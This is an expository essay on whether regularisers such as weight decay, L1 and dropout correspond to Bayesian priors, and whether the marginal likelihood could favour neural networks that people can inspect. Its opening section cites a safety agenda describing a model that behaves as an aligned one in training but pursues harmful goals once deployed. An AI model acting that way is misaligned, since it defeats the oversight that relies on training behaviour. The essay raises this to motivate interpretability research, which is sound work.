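# Regularisers as Bayesian Priors: Can the Marginal Likelihood Favour Networks That People Can Inspect?

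## Penalties, priors and the question of inspectable networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match a set of examples. Many different settings of the weights usually achieve this, and the resulting networks can give different outputs for inputs that aren't among the examples. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gave an early demonstration, using 100 copies of BERT, a language model, trained on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentences like those in the training data. But their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on a test that swaps subject and object, where the correct answer is that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

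Inductive bias is everything other than the data that determines which solution a network learns among those that fit the data. It includes the architecture (how the units connect), the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), the initialisation (the weights' starting values) and the regulariser. A regulariser is a term in the training objective, or a feature of the training procedure, that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Weight decay, a very common regulariser, shrinks every weight a little at each step. Engineers mostly make these choices by trial and error. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory but concede that it plays little role in daily practice, although anyone running an experiment can record every weight and gradient.

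The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats inductive bias as a safety problem. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, notes that infinitely many functions match a training set but diverge elsewhere, so a system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on its biases rather than its training score. Some biases lead to concepts that carry over to new situations, while others lead to fragile shortcuts, privacy leaks or flattery. The worst case listed is a model that behaves in training exactly as an aligned one would, so that training scores cannot distinguish the two, but pursues harmful goals once deployed. AISI adds that people cannot easily interpret frontier models in deployment, and concludes that understanding and steering the biases is the most practical defence. A more ambitious plan would be to steer the biases towards networks that people can interpret, and then inspect them.

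### A straight line through three points

The vocabulary for that plan comes from statistics, and a straight line is enough to introduce it. Suppose someone takes three measurements, all at $x = 1$, and gets $y = 1.8$, $2.0$ and $2.2$. The model is the line $y = a + bx$, with two weights, the intercept $a$ and the slope $b$. The training loss measures how badly a given pair of weights fits the data, here by adding up squared errors:

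$$L(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} (y_i - a - b x_i)^2$$

Every line through the point $(1, 2)$ has a loss of 0.08, which is the lowest loss any line can have. Together, these lines give every possible value of $y$ at $x = 10$.

The likelihood expresses the same fit as a probability. If each measurement equals the line's value plus bell-shaped random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the probability density of the data $D$, given the weights, is

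$$p(D \mid a,b) = \prod_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y_i - a - b x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The lines with the lowest loss are also the lines with the highest likelihood, so nothing has changed yet. A prior does change something. It is a probability distribution over the weights, fixed before the data come in, and a simple one makes small weights more probable than large ones, with a width $s$:

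$$p(a,b) = \frac{1}{2\pi s^2} \exp\left(-\frac{a^2 + b^2}{2 s^2}\right)$$

Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

$$p(a,b \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid a,b)\, p(a,b)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability the model gives the data, averaged over the prior. It is the same for every line, so it doesn't affect which line is most probable. But it differs between priors, which makes it relevant below.

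Someone who has never heard of Bayes might instead add a penalty to the loss and minimise the sum, with a number $\lambda$ for the penalty's strength:

$$L(a,b) + \lambda\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

With a very small $\lambda$, the minimum is almost exactly at $a = 1$, $b = 1$, because that line has the smallest $a^2 + b^2$ of all lines through $(1, 2)$. It predicts 11 at $x = 10$. A penalty on the slope alone, $\lambda b^2$, gives the flat line $a = 2$, $b = 0$, which predicts 2. Both lines fit the measurements, so the choice between these predictions depends on the regulariser.

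Penalised training returns one line, while the posterior is a distribution over lines, so the natural comparison is with the line where the posterior density is highest, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The squared penalty and the bell-shaped prior clearly push the estimate in the same direction. Whether every regulariser corresponds to a prior is a separate question, and much of the argument below depends on the answer.

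### Weights, functions and algorithms

"Solution" can refer to the weights, to the function they compute (which output goes with which input), or to the internal algorithm (the steps the network takes from input to output). The distinction hardly matters for the straight line, because each pair $(a, b)$ gives a different line, but it does matter for neural networks.

The function $|x|$, which turns negative numbers positive, can be computed with two units that each output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, because $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. Doubling the weight into one unit and halving the weight out of it changes the weights but not the function or the algorithm. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built this network by hand inside a larger one, with four layers of 20 units, and trained other networks of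 the same shape on samples of $|x|$. The trained networks fitted the samples, but networks of this kind generally fail to continue the V shape in any systematic way outside the sampled range. One weight in the hand-built network sets the slope of both arms, whereas changing a weight in a trained network seldom gives a coherent variation on the curve.

The difference appeared again when Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds of network further, using only positive inputs and moving the target slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and back, twenty times. The hand-built networks preserved their outputs for negative inputs far better. That advantage disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which is unrelated to the symmetry built into the network. The tidy algorithm therefore helped with only some later changes.

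These networks share a function only on the range where the training data lie. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner case. Its networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues then used stochastic gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures are practically identical.

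The two networks have little in common internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth, and one weight controls how far the mouth opens. The trained network has no symmetric pattern until the output layer, after twelve layers of what Kumar and colleagues call a disorganised patchwork, and changes to its weights smear the picture. Kumar and colleagues considered whether the tidy features might be present but hidden by the choice of basis, but analyses that do not depend on the basis still showed the disorder. They acknowledge that the domain is a toy one, and the tidy network came from people selecting pictures they liked, which is not how language models are trained.

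The two skull networks compute the same function, so neither the loss nor any prior defined only over functions can distinguish them. A preference for readable networks over others that compute the same function therefore has to act on the weights or on the path training takes through them.

### Measuring whether a person can inspect a network

Kumar and colleagues judged readability largely by eye, which works for the skull networks, but larger networks need a definition. An inspectable solution is a trained network whose internal computation a person can describe correctly with reasonable effort, and both correctness and effort need to be measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates three requirements for an explanation: faithfulness to the model's actual computation, legibility to a human reader, and coverage beyond the examples that suggested it. It also warns that features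 can look cleaner while losing information that faithfulness requires.

The most convenient proxy for effort is the size of a circuit, meaning the set of units and connections in a network that suffices for one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied small language models in which they had forced most weights to zero. For each of 20 simple Python coding tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, then counted its connections. The loss has to be fixed because accepting worse performance allows a smaller circuit. The circuit that decides whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy, and researcher time is perhaps the most direct measure of effort in this literature. They also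 interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about one researcher-day.

Checking whether a circuit is correct is harder. The standard test replaces the signals outside the circuit with uninformative values, such as zeros, their averages, or values recorded on a different input, and checks whether the circuit still does the job. Gao and colleagues used averages. They also ran the reverse test, deleting the circuit and keeping everything else, which badly damaged performance.

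Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, give reason to distrust such scores for choosing between rival circuits. They compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found in pretrained language models, replacing signals from outside each circuit with values from other inputs. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the full model's answers on fresh inputs. The rate of such reversals can depend heavily on the type of replacement. In a separate experiment with edited circuits for a number-comparison task, it was 4.4% with values from other inputs and 53.4% with zeros. Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the altered signals around the circuit, and restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors. Their measure of agreement shares the problem,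 because it too runs the circuit with the rest of the model replaced. It also counts matching answers, whereas the score compares whole probability distributions, so some of the reversals may come from the change of metric.

A different kind of test asks whether a written explanation lets someone predict what the network will do. There are several ways to keep score:

- *NeuronScope* (2026) has a simulator predict a unit's activity on held-out inputs from the explanation alone, and takes the correlation with the true activity.
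- *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes down to single weights, and measures how much of the effect of deleting a weight the explanation accounts for.
- In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) people do the predicting: participants see the explanation but not the AI's decision, and the score is the share of 20 decisions they get right.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares an observer's accuracy with the explanation to accuracy without it, a sensible precaution given how many decisions an observer could guess anyway.

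The most persuasive predictions concern failures that nobody had looked for. Gao and colleagues worked out that one of their models tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause this mistake in both the isolated circuit and the full model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability.

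Prediction and removal tests can give different results. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) to classify strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well: that opening and closing marks are equal in number, or that they nest properly. Training included no strings such as ")(", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings but differed on the new ones. Some had attention patterns, which show how much a network draws on each position in the string, that tracked nesting on the familiar strings. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. When the researchers flattened the attention, some of these networks followed the nesting rule less well,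 but others followed it better. In the latter, the pattern reliably indicated the nesting rule but, if anything, hindered it. Such a pattern could still help an inspector predict behaviour, but an inspector trying to repair the mechanism would be working on the wrong part. Any claim that one network is more inspectable than another therefore needs to specify the measure used.

### The argument in four premises

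The hope of choosing a bias that yields readable networks rests on an argument with four premises.

1. Regularisers are priors: to train with a penalty is to hold some weights more probable than others before seeing the data.
2. The marginal likelihood can choose among those priors, in kind and in strength, from the training data.
3. The chosen prior governs which solution training finds.
4. The solutions it favours are easier for people to inspect.

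The approach is attractive because, if all four hold, a developer can compute a score from the training data, use it to set the regulariser, and get a network that people can read, without anyone having to define "readable".

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Stopping training early changes which solution a network reaches but adds no term to the objective, so it may not correspond to a prior in the exact sense that a squared penalty does. The marginal likelihood might rank priors badly, or require too much computation for all but small networks. Training follows a path from a starting point and could end at a solution to which the posterior gives little weight. The effect of a regulariser can also depend on architecture. In the parentheses experiments, weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule more common in networks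 with two. Finally, a simple network might still be impossible to inspect, just as a compressed text file is shorter than the original but unreadable to people.

If the marginal likelihood turned out to be a poor way to compare priors, a developer could still choose a prior by hand, or by trial on held-out data, and keep the rest of the plan. It would be more serious if the favoured solutions were no easier to inspect, because no improvement in the statistics would help.

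## When a penalty is the logarithm of a prior

Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum like the one minimised in penalised training. A short calculation can therefore show when a penalty written into the training objective corresponds to a prior. Some of the most widely used regularisers do not meet the conditions.

### The squared penalty

The noise and the prior from the straight-line example, both Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variances $\sigma^2$ and $s^2$, carry over to any network. For $N$ measurements and a network with weights $w$ and output $f(x, w)$, the negative logarithm of the posterior density is

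$$-\log p(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - f(x_i, w)\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_j w_j^2 + \text{constant}$$

The constant collects everything that does not depend on $w$, including the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ does not move the minimum, and it leaves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - f(x_i, w)\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\,\|w\|^2$$

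where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. This is the penalised loss with $\lambda = \sigma^2/s^2$, and the weights that minimise it are exactly the MAP estimate. The derivation does not require $f$ to be a straight line. It does assume that training reaches the lowest point, which for a deep network is a large assumption.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, $\lambda$ is 0.25. For the three measurements at $x = 1$ in the earlier example, the minimum is then at $a = b = 0.96$, and the prediction at $x = 10$ is 10.56, compared with 11 under a negligible penalty. The line depends only on the ratio of the variances, so $\sigma = 1$ with $s = 2$ gives the same one. But the posterior is then twice as wide, and the marginal likelihood is different. A value of $\lambda$ therefore identifies a prior only if the noise level $\sigma$ is also given.

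Training software usually averages the loss over the examples instead of adding it up. Dividing the whole expression by $N$ gives

$$\lambda_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N s^2}$$

which is about 0.083 for the three measurements and would be 0.00025 for a thousand. This is easy to overlook when a data set grows. An engineer who goes from a thousand examples to a million and leaves $\lambda_{\text{mean}}$ alone has, on the Bayesian reading, cut the variance of the prior by a factor of 1,000. Under a fixed prior the penalty should have become a thousand times weaker.

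The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is already a negative log-likelihood, so $\sigma$ drops out. If the loss is averaged over the training examples and the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, then $\lambda = 1/(N s^2)$. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier with $\lambda = 0.0125$ on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. This penalty is equivalent to a prior that gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.04.

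Going from a penalty back to a prior requires one more condition. A penalty $\lambda R(w)$ on the summed squared error corresponds to a prior proportional to $\exp(-\lambda R(w)/2\sigma^2)$, which must have a finite integral over all possible weights. The penalty on the slope alone, $\lambda b^2$, does not meet this condition because it ignores the intercept, so the matching "prior" is flat over the intercept's infinite range. The penalised estimate is still well defined, but the marginal likelihood is not, because the height of the flat prior is arbitrary. Anyone who wants to compare priors by their marginal likelihood has to rule out such cases or repair them.

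### Penalties that produce zeros

The Laplace prior has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian:

$$p(w_j) = \frac{1}{2b}\exp\left(-\frac{|w_j|}{b}\right)$$

Its negative logarithm is $|w_j|/b$ plus a constant. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ as before gives the L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2/b$.

The two penalties behave differently even with one weight and one direct measurement $y$ of it. With $\sigma = 0.5$ again, $s = 1$ for the Gaussian prior and $b = 1$ for the Laplace prior, $\lambda$ is 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. Under the squared penalty, the estimated weight is always $0.8y$. Under the L1 penalty, the estimate is 0.25 closer to zero than $y$, or exactly zero if $y$ is within 0.25 of zero. A measurement of 1 gives an estimate of 0.8 under the squared penalty and 0.75 under L1, while a measurement of 0.2 gives 0.16 and 0.

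An engineer who wants few connections could also charge for each non-zero weight directly. The prior behind this penalty is called spike-and-slab. Each weight is exactly zero with probability $1 - \rho$ (the spike), and otherwise comes from a Gaussian with variance $s^2$ (the slab). If $k$ weights are non-zero, the same steps give a penalty of

$$2\sigma^2 k\left[\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho} + \log\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right)\right] + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\|w\|^2$$

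With $\sigma = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, each non-zero weight adds a fixed penalty of about 1.56, on top of its squared penalty. A weight is worth keeping only if it reduces the summed squared error by more than the two combined.

This formula compares a probability at zero with a probability density everywhere else, and densities depend on the unit of measurement. Expressing the weights in thousandths multiplies $s$ by 1,000 and raises the charge by 3.45, although the problem is unchanged. The count penalty therefore matches the prior exactly only once the unit is fixed.

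Finding the best set of non-zero weights also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added weight. A common substitute replaces the spike with a narrow Gaussian, so that both parts of the prior are smooth. In *Likelihood-guided Regularization in Attention Based Models*, Salem and Kim (2025) started from a prior of this type for image-classifying transformers. They gave every weight its own on-off switch, then approximated the posterior over the switches instead of trying every combination. A smooth prior pulls weights towards zero but has no corner there to hold them at exactly zero, so any exact zeros must come from the switches.

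### A mode is not a typical draw

The L1 estimate contains exact zeros. A random draw from the Laplace prior contains none, because a continuous distribution gives no probability to any single value. This would be a technicality if the draws were nearly sparse, with a few large entries and many negligible ones. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, showed that they aren't. If someone keeps only the largest fraction $\kappa$ of the entries in a long Laplace vector, the share of the total absolute size that is lost approaches

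$$1 - \kappa\left(1 + \log\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)$$

For $\kappa = 0.1$ this is 0.67, so the largest tenth of the entries accounts for a third of the total, compared with practically all of it in a vector drawn from a spike-and-slab prior with $\rho = 0.1$.

The difference affects estimation. Suppose $N$ unknowns follow a Laplace distribution, the prior that corresponds to the L1 penalty, and we take $m$ random linear measurements of them, with $m$ smaller than $N$. *Reconciling "priors" and "priors" without prejudice?* (Gribonval, 2012) reports that ordinary least squares still does better than L1 unless $m$ is at least about $0.15N$. L1 performs well when most of the unknowns are exactly zero, for a geometric reason. Gribonval and colleagues note that with $k$ non-zero entries, it needs only about $2ek\log(N/k)$ measurements to recover them all, whatever their values. For 100 non-zero entries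 among a million, that is roughly 5,000 measurements. So L1's success is poor evidence that the unknowns follow a Laplace distribution.

Gaussian priors have a milder version of the same problem. The density is highest at zero, but most of the probability lies elsewhere, since a draw of $d$ weights nearly always has a length close to $s\sqrt{d}$. For a million weights with the standard deviation $s = 0.04$ computed above, the length is about 40.

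Some training procedures return a sample from the posterior instead of the MAP estimate. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) analyses one of these, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise of strength $T$ to each step of gradient descent with weight decay $\gamma$. The noise keeps the weights moving, and in the limit of very small steps their long-run distribution is exactly a posterior under a Gaussian prior with variance $T/\gamma$. Weight decay is therefore the logarithm of a prior in this setting. The noise strength $T$ also supplies the information missing from $\lambda$, because it sets both the prior's variance and the assumed measurement noise.

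### One penalty, more than one prior

Many statisticians would prefer to summarise a posterior by its mean, which has the smallest expected squared error, rather than by the MAP estimate. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, proved that the posterior mean also solves a penalised problem, whatever the prior, but the penalty is generally not the negative logarithm of that prior. His proof covers denoising, where each unknown has one measurement with independent Gaussian noise.

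A small example makes the gap concrete. Suppose $w$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, with equal probability, and $\sigma = 0.5$. After a measurement $y$, the posterior mean is $\tanh(4y)$, an S-shaped curve between $-1$ and $+1$. The same number is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$(y - z)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z\,\mathrm{artanh}(z) + \tfrac{1}{4}\log(1 - z^2) - z^2$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Someone who saw only this objective, and read everything after the first term as a log prior, would infer that $w$ can be anywhere between $-1$ and $+1$. They would give the value 0 about 27% of the density at either end. The prior that actually produced the estimate rules 0 out.

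Not every penalty yields a posterior mean. Gribonval points out that any penalty that does must be smooth. The L1 penalty has a corner at zero, so the L1-penalised estimate is not the posterior mean under any prior. Gribonval's longer paper, *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, extends the denoising result to general linear measurements with correlated noise. For a linear model with a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean and mode coincide, so the squared penalty gives both.

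None of these proofs covers neural networks, but they show that equating a penalty with a particular prior is an interpretation, which the penalty alone does not determine. A developer who wants to compute a marginal likelihood has to choose one interpretation, because different priors behind the same estimate give different marginal likelihoods.

### Changing coordinates moves the mode

The density $w\exp(-w)$ for positive $w$ has derivative $(1 - w)\exp(-w)$, so its mode is at $w = 1$. Changing the variable to $u = \log w$ multiplies the density by $dw/du = w$. The density in $u$ is therefore $w^2\exp(-w)$, which has its maximum at $w = 2$.

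The distribution is the same in both descriptions. The probability that $w$ is below 1 is 26% in each, and the median marks the same value. But the mode moves, because stretching the axis thins out the density more in some places than in others. MAP estimates therefore depend on the choice of parameterisation, which has nothing to do with the data or anyone's beliefs.

In neural networks this choice is part of the architecture. Suppose a single weight $w$ is replaced by two successive weights $u$ and $v$, so that $w = uv$ and the function is as simple as before. For a given product, the squared penalty $u^2 + v^2$ is smallest when $u$ and $v$ have equal magnitude, where it equals $2|w|$. A squared penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the two factors therefore selects the same $w$ as an L1 penalty of strength $2\lambda$ on their product, and it can set $w$ to exactly zero. However, the product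 of two Gaussian variables doesn't have a Laplace distribution, so the Gaussian prior on the factors and the Laplace prior on the product are different priors with the same MAP estimate of $w$.

Whether a squared penalty favours sparse connections can therefore depend on how the designer parameterised the network. Rescaling the weights into and out of a unit, as in the earlier $|x|$ network, causes a related problem for estimates of the marginal likelihood.

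### Weight decay outside the objective

Engineers often use "weight decay" and "L2 regularisation" as synonyms. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) they are right. With learning rate $\eta$ (the size of each step) and a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, whose gradient is $\lambda w$, one step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\nabla L + \lambda w\right) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\nabla L$$

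Adding the penalty to the loss and shrinking the weights directly are the same operation.

Language models mostly train with a different optimiser, Adam, which divides the gradient for each weight by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient too, and weights with large gradients shrink less. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, keeps the shrinkage out of the division:

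$$w_j \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_j - \eta\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}$$

Here $m_j$ is a running average of the loss gradient and $v_j$ is a running average of the squared gradient. The weight stops moving when $m_j + \lambda\sqrt{v_j}\,w_j = 0$. A squared penalty of strength $\lambda\sqrt{v_j}$ gives the same condition, so the strength of the penalty differs from weight to weight. If one weight's gradients are typically around 0.1 and another's are around 10, the penalty on the second weight is 100 times as strong.

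AdamW's shrinkage is not the gradient of any fixed log prior, because $v_j$ depends on the data and changes during training, while a prior must be set before the data are seen. In the idealised case without noise or averaging, Adam's step reduces to the sign of the gradient, and each weight settles either where its gradient vanishes or at a limit of $\pm 1/\lambda$. A fixed prior that is flat between those limits and zero outside would give the same resting points. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the limits are $\pm 10$, so this is a much weaker preference than the Gaussian one usually associated with weight decay.

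### Normalisation layers

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts a unit's average over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling all the weights into the unit doubles both the signal and its standard deviation, so the normalised output stays the same.

Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what happens to the squared penalty when the weights $\alpha w$ compute the same function as $w$ for every positive $\alpha$. Shrinking the weights then always reduces the penalty without changing the fit or making the function any simpler. Strictly speaking, the penalised loss has no minimum, because the weights can keep shrinking towards zero, so there is no MAP estimate.

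The full Bayesian treatment is no better. Only the direction of the weights affects the function, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero makes all directions equally likely, whatever its width. Changing $s$ therefore does not change the prior over functions, so the marginal likelihood is the same for every value of $s$ and cannot be used to choose one.

Weight decay still affects training by changing the size of the steps. Halving the weights doubles their gradient, and a step of a given length turns a shorter vector through a larger angle. Van Laarhoven combined the two effects into an effective learning rate of $\eta/\|w\|^2$ for SGD. In his model of a converged network, gradient noise makes the weights grow and decay shrinks them, and the two effects balance when the length of the weight vector is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$. The effective learning rate is then proportional to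 $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ acts as a second learning-rate setting.

His experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Settings with the same effective learning rate gave roughly the same test error. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every update, $\lambda$ had almost no influence except at very large values.

The argument applies only approximately to transformers, because they are not perfectly insensitive to the scale of their weights. Still, *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) reports a consistent trend across five ways of normalising a transformer, with loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) becoming more frequent as weight decay increased. There would be no reason to expect this if the penalty only expressed a preference for simple functions.

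### What weight decay does in modern training

D'Angelo and colleagues tested this directly, first with image classifiers that pass over their data many times. They trained a ResNet18, a common image network, with large or small initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to the same small value at the end of every run. Runs with the same $\lambda$ finished with equal training loss and equal weight norm, so their penalised loss was also equal. Their test errors differed, and the best results came only from large initial learning rates. If the penalised loss is a negative log posterior, these networks had the same posterior density, so posterior density cannot explain the difference in test error.

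D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay works by keeping SGD noisy. Without it, a classifier that fits all its examples can lower its loss indefinitely by growing its weights, and the noise from sampling the data in batches vanishes along with the loss. Weight decay stops this growth, so the noise persists. They conjecture that the noise then acts as a penalty on the network's Jacobian, a measure of how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in the weights. In support, combinations of learning rate and weight decay with the same product $\eta\lambda$ gave similar test errors, with the best results at a product near 0.005 on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. Van Laarhoven's effective learning rate depends on the same product, although D'Angelo and colleagues do not rely on scale invariance. Their account remains a conjecture, and they say that they prove no new theory.

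D'Angelo and colleagues have clearer evidence for language models. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters in nearly a single pass over the text, which left little opportunity to overfit. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no weight decay. A prior cannot explain this, because a penalised minimum never fits the training data better than the unpenalised one. When they turned weight decay off and adjusted the learning rate to give the same effective rate throughout training, the entire loss curve matched that of training with weight decay. The match required high-precision arithmetic. In bfloat16, the low-precision number format standard for language models, runs without weight decay broke down at a learning rate of 0.001, and weight decay prevented the breakdown.

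They conclude in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but write "seldom" in the paper's conclusion. "Seldom" suits the evidence better, because they acknowledge running no truly large-scale experiments.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares diffusion models with models that predict text word by word, all with about a billion parameters. In a single pass over 96 billion tokens (word fragments), neither type benefited from weight decay, and both converged faster without it. The GPT-2 experiments, by contrast, found a small improvement from weight decay, though the models and settings differ in many ways. When the diffusion models saw one billion tokens 96 times over, weight decay improved their final results. This is roughly what we would expect if weight decay acted as a prior, since a prior should have the most influence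 when distinct data are scarce. It doesn't show that a prior is the cause, because repeating the data also changes the path of training.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with stronger weight decay in initial training gained more from later training on specific tasks. They also overfit the training data less, and a linear rule could separate their representations more easily. The loss in initial training does not capture these benefits. The results weigh against the claim that weight decay has no regularising effect on language models. They don't restore the Gaussian prior, though, because the correspondence with a prior doesn't predict better adaptation later on.

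The path of training can matter even when the objective contains an exact squared penalty. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied the sharpness of the loss, its curvature in the steepest direction. Under gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it hovers around $2/\eta$, where steps begin to overshoot. A penalty of strength $\gamma$ adds $\gamma$ to the curvature in every direction, so it should lower this level by $\gamma$. For a simple fully connected network with $\eta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, the level should have dropped from 100 to 99.98, but it dropped to about 80, a fall about a thousand times larger than expected. Convolutional networks showed no such drop, although weight decay did damp their oscillations. These small experiments used a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, so the numbers may not carry over to large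 models.

### Early stopping and dropout

Early stopping adds no term to the objective, so its prior has to be inferred from the result. Along a single direction in weight space, a quadratic loss has the form $\frac{1}{2}h(w - \hat{w})^2$, with curvature $h$ and a minimum at $\hat{w}$. In $t$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent from zero covers a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta h)^t$ of the distance to $\hat{w}$. Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ instead puts the minimum at a fraction $h/(h + \lambda)$ of that distance. For small steps and low curvature, the two fractions agree if $\lambda \approx 1/(\eta t)$, so stopping earlier resembles a stronger penalty.

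How good is the agreement elsewhere? With $\eta = 0.01$ and 100 steps, the matching penalty is $\lambda = 1$:

| Curvature $h$ | Fraction reached by early stopping | Fraction reached with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

The match is close in the flat direction and poor in the steep one, where early stopping hardly shrinks the weight. An exact match would need a separate penalty for each direction, from about 0.95 in the flattest to 0.0003 in the steepest. These penalties would depend on the curvatures, which come from the data, so they have the same defect as AdamW's. The comparison also assumes a quadratic loss and weights that start at zero, whereas deep networks start from random weights and have a loss whose curvature changes as they train.

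Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, each with probability $p$, and scales up the survivors to compensate. For linear regression, where the "units" are the inputs, its average effect has an exact form. The expected loss is

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\right)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2$$

This is a squared penalty on each weight, and it is stronger for weights with larger inputs. In the straight-line example all the inputs are 1, including the constant that multiplies the intercept. Dropping each of the two terms with probability 1/13 then gives a penalty of exactly 0.25, and the same line as the Gaussian prior with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. The implied prior depends on the inputs, which many statisticians would accept because regression usually treats inputs as given and models only the outputs.

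The exact form doesn't hold in networks with hidden layers, because the inputs to a later layer depend on earlier weights and the non-linear units add further terms to the average. The Bayesian account of dropout in deep networks instead treats the random switches as part of an approximation to the posterior, with the prior chosen separately. Training adjusts the approximation to bring it closer to the posterior. Salem and Kim's method works this way, using one random draw of weights and switches at each step rather than averaging over all of them. It learns from the data how often to drop each weight, but on smaller training sets, dropping connections at a fixed rate gave higher accuracy. Such an approximation is accurate only if randomly thinned copies of one network resemble the true posterior, and the training procedure doesn't guarantee that they do.

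### Which regularisers have a prior

The table sorts the regularisers by how well the Bayesian interpretation holds. "Exact" refers to the objective or the long-run distribution, and doesn't mean that training finds the best solution.

| Regulariser | Corresponding prior | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, or weight decay under plain SGD | Exact: Gaussian | The estimate is a mode, and someone has stated the noise variance |
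| L1 penalty | Exact: Laplace | Holds for the mode only, never for the posterior mean |
| Charge per non-zero weight | Exact: spike-and-slab | Depends on the unit in which the weights are measured |
| Weight decay with added Langevin noise | Exact: Gaussian | Very small steps, and the result is a draw |
| Dropout in linear regression | Exact on average: Gaussian | Prior widths depend on the inputs |
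| Early stopping | Approximate: Gaussian | Quadratic loss, small steps, start at zero, low curvature |
| Dropout in deep networks | Approximate: a separately chosen prior | The random switches approximate the posterior |
| Squared penalty on fully normalised weights | Gaussian in form | The width has no effect on which functions are probable |
| AdamW weight decay | None known in general | A flat prior in an idealised case without noise |

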